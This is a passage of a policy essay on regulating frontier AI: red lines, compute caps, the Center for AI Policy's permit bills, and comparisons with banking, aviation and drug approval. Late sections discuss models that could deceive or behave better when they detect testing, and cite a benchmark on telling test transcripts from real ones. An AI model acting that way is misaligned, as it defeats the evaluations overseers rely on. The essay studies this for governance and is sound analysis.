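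*A Narrow Path* comes closest to an understanding requirement. Its last phase depends on a science that can measure intelligence and predict what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it. The proposal would also require developers to justify the claim that a system lacks forbidden capabilities. The science would be a collective achievement, so one company could not end the ban by explaining its own model. The justification would not always require examining the system's internals, since a developer might argue that its system was too small to be dangerous.

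The exit conditions in the other plans require safety or control. A developer might need to understand its model to provide either, but none of the conditions requires that understanding. MIRI has a practical reason to leave it out of its draft, because the US and China would not trust each other's assurances about what a model had learned. Inspectors would instead track AI chips and check how they are used.

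Limits on computing power are much easier to check than understanding, but they measure danger only roughly. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be illegal under MIRI's draft but within Aguirre's cap, which is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit. Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and MIRI acknowledges that such advances could weaken its agreement. Aguirre would add to his cap safety standards that rise with risk, and strict legal liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once.

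The way the ban ends may depend as much on the voting rules as on the evidence. If raising a cap requires an international agreement, a country that is behind in AI could refuse for commercial reasons, even after scientists had solved the safety problem. If a simple majority could raise the cap, countries eager for the profits might vote to raise it too early.

### Impossible proofs and vague lines

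Critics object that nobody can prove a model will never do something. The blogger at Semantic Structure calls the idea of a developer's proof nonsense, because the regulator would be unable to follow it after a dozen pages. A computer could check the proof instead, but Russell's article offers a more practical answer based on drug regulation. Drug regulators accept statistical limits on error from clinical trials and then question the assumptions, such as whether results from adults apply to children.

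But users look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas patients do not look for lethal combinations of doses. Stellar Moments notes that this search makes AI unlike random hazards such as earthquakes. If one prompt in a million worked and people independently tried ten million, the chance that none succeeded would be about 1 in 22,000. So a low failure rate on ordinary prompts would not be enough to show that a model respects a red line.

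Red lines can also be vague. A commenter on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter doubted that anyone could define lines that are clear and enforceable and still allow good uses of AI. He thought Russell's ban on self-replication might be one of the few candidates. But even that ban has unclear cases. For example, a coding agent may start copies of itself to divide up a task, and a regulator would have to decide whether the user's approval of the task counts as explicit human approval of the copies.

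The World Economic Forum (2025) says that good red lines should be clear, measurable and obviously unacceptable to cross. Russell would accept a definition that misses some violations, as long as a computer can apply it exactly. Human enforcers could use the broader test of what a reasonable person would consider a violation. That test works well enough for self-replication, but less well for one of the Global Call for AI Red Lines's own examples, AI that finds and exploits software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given month of attacks met that description.

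Gradual progress also makes it harder to decide where to draw a red line, because no single step is an obvious place for it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argued that AI improves through many small steps and that a model can do extremely well on tests long before it poses an existential risk. David Manheim, another writer on the forum, blames a lack of will. He complains that people keep spelling out red lines, AI crosses them, and nothing changes. His complaint supports Russell's case for removing a model from the market at once, because nobody would have to find the resolve to act after each violation.

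The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) links defining red lines to monitoring incidents, which could provide evidence for where to set the thresholds. This would suit frequent, limited harms such as defamation, but the first useful incident involving a loss of control might come too late.

### Enforcement across borders

A national ban would not bind developers abroad. The launch announcement of the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argues that separate national efforts could not manage a technology without borders. Its organisers propose a treaty, national regulators to enforce it, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Segerie thinks an inspectorate with access to the companies would already help a great deal.

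Nuclear inspectors look for material that is hard to make and hide, but anyone can copy model weights onto a few disks. Russell conceded in his July 2023 testimony that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. He proposed controlling the hardware instead, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. The chips would at first run only software signed by an authorised producer, and later require a proof of safety, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. This would be a major change for governments, companies and users.

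A treaty might also help developers stop. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop but will only if everyone else agrees. One company head told him that investors would fire anyone who held back a new system until the control problem was solved. The same executive expected governments to act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

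Inspectors also need to be independent. The blogger at Semantic Structure points to the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified airliner whose two crashes killed hundreds of people. The short-staffed US aviation regulator sometimes appointed Boeing employees as its inspectors. Requiring developers to supply the evidence would make the regulator similarly dependent on them, especially if few outsiders could judge a claim about a model's internals.

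Some critics find outright prohibition too drastic for American law. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* replies that US agencies have routinely banned unsafe products. But those products had usually hurt people before they were banned, and nobody has yet released the superintelligence that a moratorium would cover.

### How governments have responded

Fast Company South Africa reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported red lines. The IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments, has held a session on how legislators could set limits on extreme AI risks. In the UK, scores of parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's call to regulate the most powerful systems.

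The organisers of the Global Call say that diplomats from more than 20 countries have engaged with it. They held six workshops in six months, and the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreeing on the point at which a model becomes illegal is much harder than agreeing on this list.

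The US and China already share one red line. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits how the two governments use AI but does not require developers to provide evidence about their models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the organisers. But InternetUA reports that in September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "fake" and said legal restrictions would weaken the US and help China.

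As of early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement that the Global Call's organisers wanted in operation by the end of the month. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, had already asked what to do if the plan failed. The organisers' own timetable proposed a more modest outcome for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations or a statement by willing countries that would open treaty talks.

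## Permits in the Center for AI Policy's model bills

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a complete statute that specifies what a company would have to write on a permit application, who would read it, and how long the company would wait for an answer. These details can remain unsettled even when scientists agree that no AI system should copy itself. CAIP's *Release* (2024) presents the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as model legislation that members of Congress could introduce whole or borrow from. CAIP had put the draft online a month earlier, and its page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked it to one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI.

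Under the bill, a company's chance of getting a permit would depend partly on how well it could predict what its training would produce. This is one sense of "understanding," but the bill would not require developers to explain a model's internals.

### Tiers and permits

A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run the permit system, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was torn about this rule. It guards against officials who expect to return to the industry, but it excludes many of the people best able to judge a developer's claims about its model.

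The agency would sort AI systems by how much concern they raise:

| Tier | Initial definition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run of fewer than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10²⁴ operations, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register a training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
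| Extremely high concern | The agency writes a definition within 12 months | The agency writes deployment rules within 30 months |

CAIP used a threshold of 10²⁴ operations only to trigger registration and testing, though Mowshowitz thought it too low even for that. MIRI's later draft agreement would forbid all training above the same threshold. Under CAIP's rules, if a medium-concern developer's system scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency.

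CAIP's high-concern tier includes systems near the frontier because they "pose important threats that are not yet fully understood". A developer could therefore need a permit even if its model had passed every test of dangerous capabilities.

High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model weights, and deployment. Each permit is narrow. A hardware permit, for example, covers one collection of chips, and a deployment permit covers one version of a model for one set of users. A company that substantially changed either would have to apply again. Existing systems would be exempt, and specialised products such as weather forecasting tools, self-driving cars, and image generators could use a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that eligibility for the short form depends on a system's purpose rather than its capabilities, which determine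 how dangerous it is.

A training permit would also cover only the features the developer listed in its application. Mowshowitz asked what counts as a feature. Under a literal reading, a new button in a chatbot's interface might count, while a change that made the model more efficient might not, even though it could matter more for safety. Capabilities are a harder case because they can appear during training without anyone planning them, so a developer could list them all in advance only if it could predict the results of training.

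### The criteria closest to understanding

The bill's criteria for scoring applications deal with prediction more directly. The table lists the criteria closest to an understanding requirement, and one way a developer might meet each without examining its model's internals.

| Criterion | Applies to | Possible evidence from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" | Permit applications in general | A record of earlier forecasts that came true |
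| "A theory predicting" how capabilities will develop | Training | A curve fitted to the test scores of smaller models |
| A plan for results that depart from the prediction, including a possible full halt | Training | Regular comparison of test scores with the forecast |
| Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions | Deployment | Behavioural tests in many settings |
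| Mathematical proofs of robust alignment | Extremely high-concern systems | A proof about safeguards around the network |

A fitted curve could count as a "theory" under these criteria. Suppose a company has trained four models of increasing size, and their scores on a programming test rose from 20% to 30%, 40% and 50%. It could correctly predict about 60% for the next model without knowing how the models write programs. The criteria also concern capabilities, and a company could predict exactly how well its model would program but be wrong about whether the model would sabotage the programs.

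The plan for failed predictions is the most original of these provisions. Most testing rules depend on whether a model has crossed a fixed line, such as the 80% benchmark score for medium-concern systems. CAIP would also have developers treat an unexpected score as a warning. If the company in the example forecast 60% and the model scored 75%, the result might be harmless, but the company would learn that its theory was wrong while it could still stop training. It would also have to report the anomaly to the government.

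A developer could weaken this safeguard by making vague predictions. A forecast as wide as 40% to 95% would rarely fail, so it would rarely force a halt. The agency would need to give more credit for narrow forecasts than for wide ones, and CAIP left the agency to decide how.

"Robustly aligned" is even vaguer. Under that wording, an official could accept thousands of reassuring conversations as evidence, or could decide that a frontier model might be faking them and ask for evidence from its internals. For extremely high-concern systems, the agency would consider whether proofs of alignment exist, whether the architecture is fundamentally safe, and whether the system is "inherently unable" to do certain things, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or replicate on its own. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a frontier model, and even for these systems, proof is only a factor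 the agency would consider when writing its rules.

The bill's liability rules might give developers a stronger reason to understand their models than any of its permit criteria. A developer that caused harm would face strict liability, so it could have to pay even if it had been careful. It could not argue in its defense that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable. Russell had argued to the Senate that ignorance should count against developers before they release a system, and CAIP's liability rules would also make it costly after release.

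### An application from start to finish

Suppose a company needs more chips to train a more capable successor to its chatbot. Its hardware permit doesn't cover a substantially larger cluster, so it applies for a new permit and describes how it checks its customers' identities, secures its systems and guards the building against theft.

The company's training application states the most capable system it intends to build, why that system would be safe, how much computing power it will use, and how the company will keep the model from escaping during training. The company predicts that the model will score between 60% and 70% on a difficult programming test. Three randomly chosen human officials from the agency, called "AI Judges", consider the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days, although CAIP's draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack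 the capacity to meet this deadline.

The panel can approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. In this example, it approves the training run but requires an outside audit and liability insurance. Two-thirds of the way through training, the model scores 78%. The company halts training, as it had promised in its plan for failed predictions, and reports the result.

If training resumes and finishes, the company still needs permits to hold the new weights and to deploy the model. Its deployment application must address alignment, monitoring, shutdown, and the danger that the model could spread by itself or speed up AI research. By then the company has paid for the training run, and Mowshowitz worried that it could not know in advance what score would be enough. Three successive 60-day reviews, for training, weights and deployment, would take 180 days even if the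 agency met every deadline.

A company that was refused a permit could appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which could consider the issues afresh, and then to the courts. Training the model despite the refusal would be a felony, while using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz disliked this difference because a company that expected a refusal might do better not to apply.

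Random selection makes it harder for a company to lobby or befriend the people who will decide its case, but it also makes the outcome depend partly on luck. Suppose 30% of the agency's judges would approve a model, and approval takes two votes out of three. A random panel would approve it about 22% of the time. If the company could resubmit to new panels that each decided independently, its chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be about 52%, even though most of the judges thought the model unsafe. Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions under a random system. Sending them back to the original panel would at least remove the incentive to resubmit in the hope of more favorable judges.

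He also thought the appeals process protected against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is so serious, but the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model. By contrast, Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, thought the same structure favoured refusing permits. He praised a provision giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

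Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB*, doubted that judges should decide appeals about permits. This reader would have technical experts decide them and judges ensure only that the process was fair. The change would matter a great deal for evidence about model internals, because a lawyer can tell whether a company submitted an explanation far more easily than whether the explanation is right.

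### Scores and discretion

Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims and called it forceful, flawed and thoughtful. He objected mainly that the permit process turned safety into a score. He wanted clear requirements that every applicant must meet, and feared that an official would approve an applicant for meeting seven criteria out of ten.

The objection is especially serious for an understanding requirement. Mowshowitz lists eight criteria for a training permit in the bill. CAIP set no pass mark, but suppose the agency gave up to 10 points for each criterion and required 60 out of 80. A company with no theory of how capabilities develop and no plan for failed predictions could still pass if it got full marks on the other six criteria, which include security and budgeting. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum for each criterion. It would also have to explain any decision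 not to require something on its list, which might push it towards firmer rules.

Scoring also gives officials a lot of discretion. They could consider an applicant's reputation, resources and willingness to carry out its plans, as well as its record of forecasting. Mowshowitz feared that this would let an administration deny permits to companies it disliked, and named Elon Musk as a possible target. The forecasting criterion could shut out newcomers even if every official were fair, because a company that has never trained a frontier model has no record of predicting what one can do. An agency could reduce this disadvantage by letting new companies make sealed forecasts about models that others are training.

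Mowshowitz did not favor removing the agency's discretion. He argued that companies could work around any fixed set of technical rules, so rules that allowed no judgment would have to be much stricter to provide the same protection. He accepted that the agency needed room to act quickly, but wanted Congress to give it more guidance.

The undefined top tier also troubled Mowshowitz. The agency would have a year to decide which systems were of extremely high concern and a further 18 months to write the rules for deploying them. He expected that no such system could meet the listed considerations with current methods, though he thought Dalrymple's research or a new architecture might change this for the first two, safe architecture and proof. He therefore read the provision as a ban on systems above a threshold that the agency would set later. That reading fits CAIP's aims in *Introducing the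 Center for AI Policy*, which predicted that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years.

Open-weight models would also have trouble getting a permit, although the bill directs officials to consider their benefits and forbids automatic decisions against them. By Mowshowitz's count, a developer that published its weights would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, since it could not monitor the model, shut it down or control later changes. Users could also train the alignment away, so officials could learn little about the versions in use from evidence about the version the company examined.

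### The charge of prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraints are government measures that stop speech before it reaches anyone, and American courts presume them unconstitutional. Mowshowitz quoted Duffield's one-sentence criticism and complained that critics of this kind condemn every bill in the same terms. He did not answer the charge on legal grounds, but wished that someone would estimate how likely each bill was to survive in court.

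The charge is weaker against a permit to assemble a cluster of chips, which regulates machinery, than against a permit to release a model. A release permit is closer to a licence to publish, particularly for open weights, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech. CAIP's defenders could reply that the government would be regulating what a system can do, such as help to build a weapon, and not its developers' ideas.

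When courts allow officials to license expression, they still generally look for clear standards and prompt decisions. The 2024 bill is vulnerable on both counts, because officials could consider a company's reputation and the agency might miss its 60-day deadline. A criterion such as "robustly aligned" would make the standards less clear unless the agency stated what evidence was enough to meet it.

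CAIP evidently expected legal challenges to the bill. Under its severability clause, which governs what happens if part of the law is unconstitutional, judges should amend that part if striking it out would leave the Act ineffective. The critic Matt Mittelsteadt mocked this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the constitution to apply. Mowshowitz defended repairing a law rather than destroying it, but conceded that the American legal system does not allow judges to do this by default. If judges refused to amend the law, the clause would not save the permits.

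Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, pointing to its section on rulemaking. Congress can overturn an agency's rule and forbid a new one that is "substantially the same", but under the bill a 20% change in one important threshold would make a rule different enough to issue again. If Congress rejected a threshold of 5 × 10²³ operations, for example, the agency could return with 6 × 10²³. Mowshowitz agreed that this went too far and said the provision should be removed.

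The same section would have made rules easier to tighten than to relax. A court could have set aside a stricter definition or scoring criterion only with clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that removing the rule would pose no major security risk. A reader on LessWrong called this a one-way ratchet and estimated that the bill contained at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law. The agency could have required developers to understand their models' internals without another vote in Congress, by ruling that only interpretability evidence could show robust alignment. A company that thought the rule premature would have had to prove that removing it posed no major security risk.

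### The 2025 bill and private audits

In April 2025, CAIP published a successor bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which was meant to appeal more to Republicans and relied less on government officials. The Center for AI Policy (2025) describes the bill's core as certification by independent auditors, who would check that a developer had enough safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A smaller agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

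The announcement does not mention forecasting, a theory of capabilities, halts after failed predictions or mathematical proofs, but CAIP's 2024 announcement had not mentioned them either, so their absence proves little by itself. The change in what someone has to certify is more informative. An auditor could judge a company's safeguards adequate because it limited the model's internet access and monitored its users, even if nobody at the company could explain the model or predict its abilities. Auditors who thought such knowledge necessary could ask for it, but companies would have an obvious reason to prefer auditors who did not.

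Mandatory audits would still give outsiders more power than they usually have. CAIP argued that when a company hires evaluators voluntarily, they have little leverage and often test a preview version in a hurry. If the company could not release its model without their approval, they could insist on seeing the final version, and perhaps its internals. A similar power might have helped the investigators at OpenAI in July 2026, who could not query the main model involved.

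The 2025 bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system costs less than that to develop, so a company that built only one might be exempt. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, answered a critic by quoting a clause of its model legislation that lets the agency update technical thresholds as algorithms become more efficient. The clause's examples are the definitions of developers, chips and clusters.

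### What became of the bills

On its *Model Legislation* page (2025), CAIP calls the 2025 bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. CAIP invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill and did not insist on credit.

CAIP closed for lack of money within weeks of publishing the bill, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*. Green-Lowe blamed donors who had no formal criteria for grants and gave too much weight to one founder's loss of interest. A former employee also pointed to hasty hiring. The closure is weak evidence about the merits of the permit system, since the donors who turned CAIP down offered few specific criticisms.

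No member of Congress appears to have introduced either bill. CAIP reported that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their own bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence, but none of those bills passed. CAIP did not name the offices, so outsiders cannot tell which bills contain its edits.

The closest parallel in the Senate was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, from Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Hassan's office described a new review office in the Commerce Department to deal with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill grew out of the senators' earlier plan, which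 AGORA archives as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. The plan covers oversight of hardware, development and deployment, much like CAIP's stages, but the senators published it in the same month as CAIP's announcement, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. They also concentrated on people misusing AI and made no provision for misaligned models, the danger that evidence about internals would mainly address.

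## Rules on understanding in banking, aviation and medicine

Supporters of an understanding requirement often say that other industries do not deploy what they do not understand, which is partly true of banks and aircraft but false of medicines. Russell made a narrower claim in his Senate testimony, that companies must show that aircraft and medicines meet safety criteria before selling them. A company can sometimes do that without being able to explain how its product works.

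### Model risk in banks

A bank's model is usually far simpler than a chatbot, and might be a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how banks should control such models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The regulators expected a bank to document the theory and logic behind each model and to support them with published research and sound industry practice. Reviewers would then assess whether the model was conceptually sound.

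Suppose a model predicts mortgage defaults from income, debts and house prices. Its developers would have to justify each variable, show that their data resembled the bank's own customers, and test how the model's estimates respond to small changes in those variables. If a 1% change in income moved the estimated risk of default from 2% to 20%, the model would be unstable and the bank might have to restrict its use. The bank would also monitor the model in use and compare its forecasts with what borrowers later did. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default in a year and 5% did, its results would be unacceptable even if the theory behind it were good.

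The reviewers should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and have no stake in the outcome of the review. The regulators called their work "effective challenge" and said it required incentives, competence and enough influence to get flaws fixed. Developers could supply information but could not be the only source. If a model's flaws were too severe to fix, the bank should reject it.

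Bank model review is fairly close to what Hubinger wanted from AI developers. But bank reviewers can compare a model with economists' theories of why people default, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's weights produce its advice.

The 2011 guidance also let a bank use a model that it had too little data to validate fully beforehand, provided that the bank told the people relying on the model about this limitation and added other controls.

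In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Conceptual soundness is still part of validation, but the regulators now say that examining a model's theory may matter only for some models. For others, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank with an opaque model could therefore study which inputs drive its estimates, or simply compare those estimates with an older model's. Agreement on 97% of loan applications would be reassuring, but the bank would still not know why the models disagreed on the other 3%, which are presumably the cases it wanted a new model for.

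The new guidance is looser in other ways. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year. Under the 2026 text, banks set the timing, and an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

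The guidance is the best American precedent for requiring companies to understand their models, but it excludes generative models, such as chatbots, and AI agents, which are the kinds of model the AI proposals are about. The regulators excluded them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which a supporter of understanding requirements would treat as a reason for more scrutiny. Banks are still supposed to control such tools through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice accompanying the change, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI.

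In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Examiners may look at what could go wrong and how much a system can do alone, rather than at how sophisticated it is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments might need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors in judging risk, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

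### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a legal duty to explain some of their decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered. The bureau thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

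One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 114 and an applicant scores 90:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Age of car | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Income | 35 | 30 | +5 |
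| Total | 90 | 115 | −25 |

The lender would probably list payment history, length of residence and age of car. It would not have to explain how or why any of them counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. The lender must name the age of the car if that was a main reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

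A lender can easily give reasons for a decision made with a scorecard because the points add up. In a neural network, the effect of a short time at an address might depend on income and debts, and two reasonable methods of dividing responsibility for the decision among the factors can produce different lists of reasons. A lender might therefore need to know quite a lot about its model to explain its decisions accurately.

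The CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection With Credit Decisions* (2022) stated that lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that their technology was too opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

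Even if strictly enforced, this duty would cover only one decision at a time. A lender could give accurate reasons for 10,000 refusals and still not know how its model would treat applicants in a recession. The lender also does not have to explain approvals to applicants, so a model that approved loans for bad reasons could go unnoticed until the borrowers defaulted. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an explanation of each harmful answer after somebody complained, which would help that person but would not help a regulator decide whether to permit the model's release.

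### Aircraft software and machine learning

Aviation authorities limit how often failures may occur in large passenger aircraft, with stricter limits for failures that have more serious consequences. The airborne software standard DO-178C, which both American and European authorities accept, requires more evidence when a software fault could do more harm.

| Worst effect of a failure | Rough limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
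|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

Testing alone could not show that software meets the strictest limit. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate.

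At the higher levels, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all code back to a requirement. This is a real understanding requirement because somebody has to know why each piece of code is there, and it is probably the best example for people who want such a requirement for AI. It also shows why neural networks are hard to certify. Nobody chose the individual weights to meet particular requirements, so engineers cannot trace them back to any.

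The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on a substitute called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA set out how developers could justify confidence in a trained model with evidence about the data, the training and the finished system. For a camera system that helps pilots find a runway, the developer would first define the weather, light and types of runway in which it may operate. The developer would then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the model on separate images, estimate how well it will perform on new ones, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the version that passed. EASA assumes in the paper that the model stops learning before approval.

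EASA treats explainability separately, and what it asks for depends on who needs the explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information, including recorded flight data, to examine how the system reached its results. Pilots need brief, timely explanations. For the runway system, these might be an outline around the detected runway and a warning when the image is too poor to trust. An engineer could provide both without explaining what each part of the network does.

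EASA also accepted that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough. In that case they should reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the system's outputs and switching to a conventional backup. In November 2025 the agency put forward NPA 2025-07, a first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, which builds on this work.

Neither the old approach nor the new one transfers easily to a general-purpose chatbot. The runway system performs one task, and the conditions in which it is permitted to operate are listed. A chatbot's developer cannot write such a list for everything people might ask, so the developer could not show that the training data cover the intended use. Learning assurance would be more promising for a narrow product built on a chatbot, such as one that only summarises maintenance records.

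### Lithium and drug approval

US law requires a drug company to show that its product is safe for the intended use and, through well-controlled studies, that it works. The company does not have to show how it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for treating mania in 1970, and the drug's label still describes its mechanism as unknown. Researchers have found several enzymes that lithium affects, but have not established which of these effects steadies a patient's mood.

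Doctors can use lithium safely without an explanation of how it works because they have other evidence. Controlled trials compared patients who took it with similar patients who did not, so researchers could separate its effect from ordinary recovery. Lithium becomes toxic at concentrations close to those that work, so doctors measure the amount in a patient's blood and usually aim for 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre when treating acute mania. The risk of poisoning is greater above 1.5.

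Trials often miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Companies and doctors therefore keep reporting problems after approval, and a drug can come off the market if the problems are serious enough.

Merck designed the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block one particular enzyme, so its main mechanism was well known. In a later trial, 46 of 1,287 patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after its approval. Knowledge of the mechanism had not kept a dangerous drug off the market, but it had led some researchers to suspect a risk to the heart years before this trial confirmed it.

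### The argument against opening the box

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that people can reasonably deploy AI before anyone has explained its internals, and that it is a fallacy to make such an explanation the decisive condition. They mainly compare AI to surgeons rather than drugs. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of her brain, relying instead on her training and exams, the results of her operations, her liability for mistakes, and the power to stop her from practising.

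There is also an argument for approving a model for a particular use, because AI can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex problem those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer. A hospital or bank could not learn from a general explanation of a model whether it would do their particular task well.

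Konrad and colleagues would instead require every important use to have six things: a defined scope, a way to check the outputs, monitoring, a named person or organisation responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital system with five of the six would score 0, even if it was extremely accurate. CAIP's scored permit criteria had no such minimum.

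This would be a demanding rule, since the existing arrangements that Konrad and colleagues graded in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice each had at least one low mark. Medicine did badly on monitoring. In a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of how the device would perform after release. Society may tolerate unexplained drugs because it monitors their effects, but monitoring of medical AI is far from complete.

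Konrad and colleagues' evidence against relying on internals is less convincing. They cite a study of a clinical model by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from the model's internal representations and how well its outputs reflected them. They conclude that understanding a model does not give people control over it, which is fair, but a regulator deciding on a permit does not need to correct the model. If researchers can detect a hazard in its internals that does not show up in its answers, that could be a good reason to refuse the permit.

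### A drug does not know it is in a trial

The comparison with medicine has a more basic weakness. A deceptive model could behave better when a researcher is watching, whereas lithium has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a 2025 benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

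They accept that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that such evidence is necessary where no other evidence is reliable. They object only to requiring it for every deployment. This is a large concession, because Hubinger and Wasil's group were mainly worried about deception by very capable models, and neither wanted regulators to rely on internals alone. The paper's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that would require a full explanation of every model in every use, including a credit-scoring tool that nobody suspects of deception.

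A surgeon is a better comparison for an AI model than a drug is, because a surgeon knows when an examiner is watching and could behave differently afterwards. But a surgeon treats one patient at a time, often with colleagues in the room, and could lose her career. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the threat of a lawsuit may not affect how any of them behave. Withdrawing a licence also helps only if there is still time to do so after the first serious failure.

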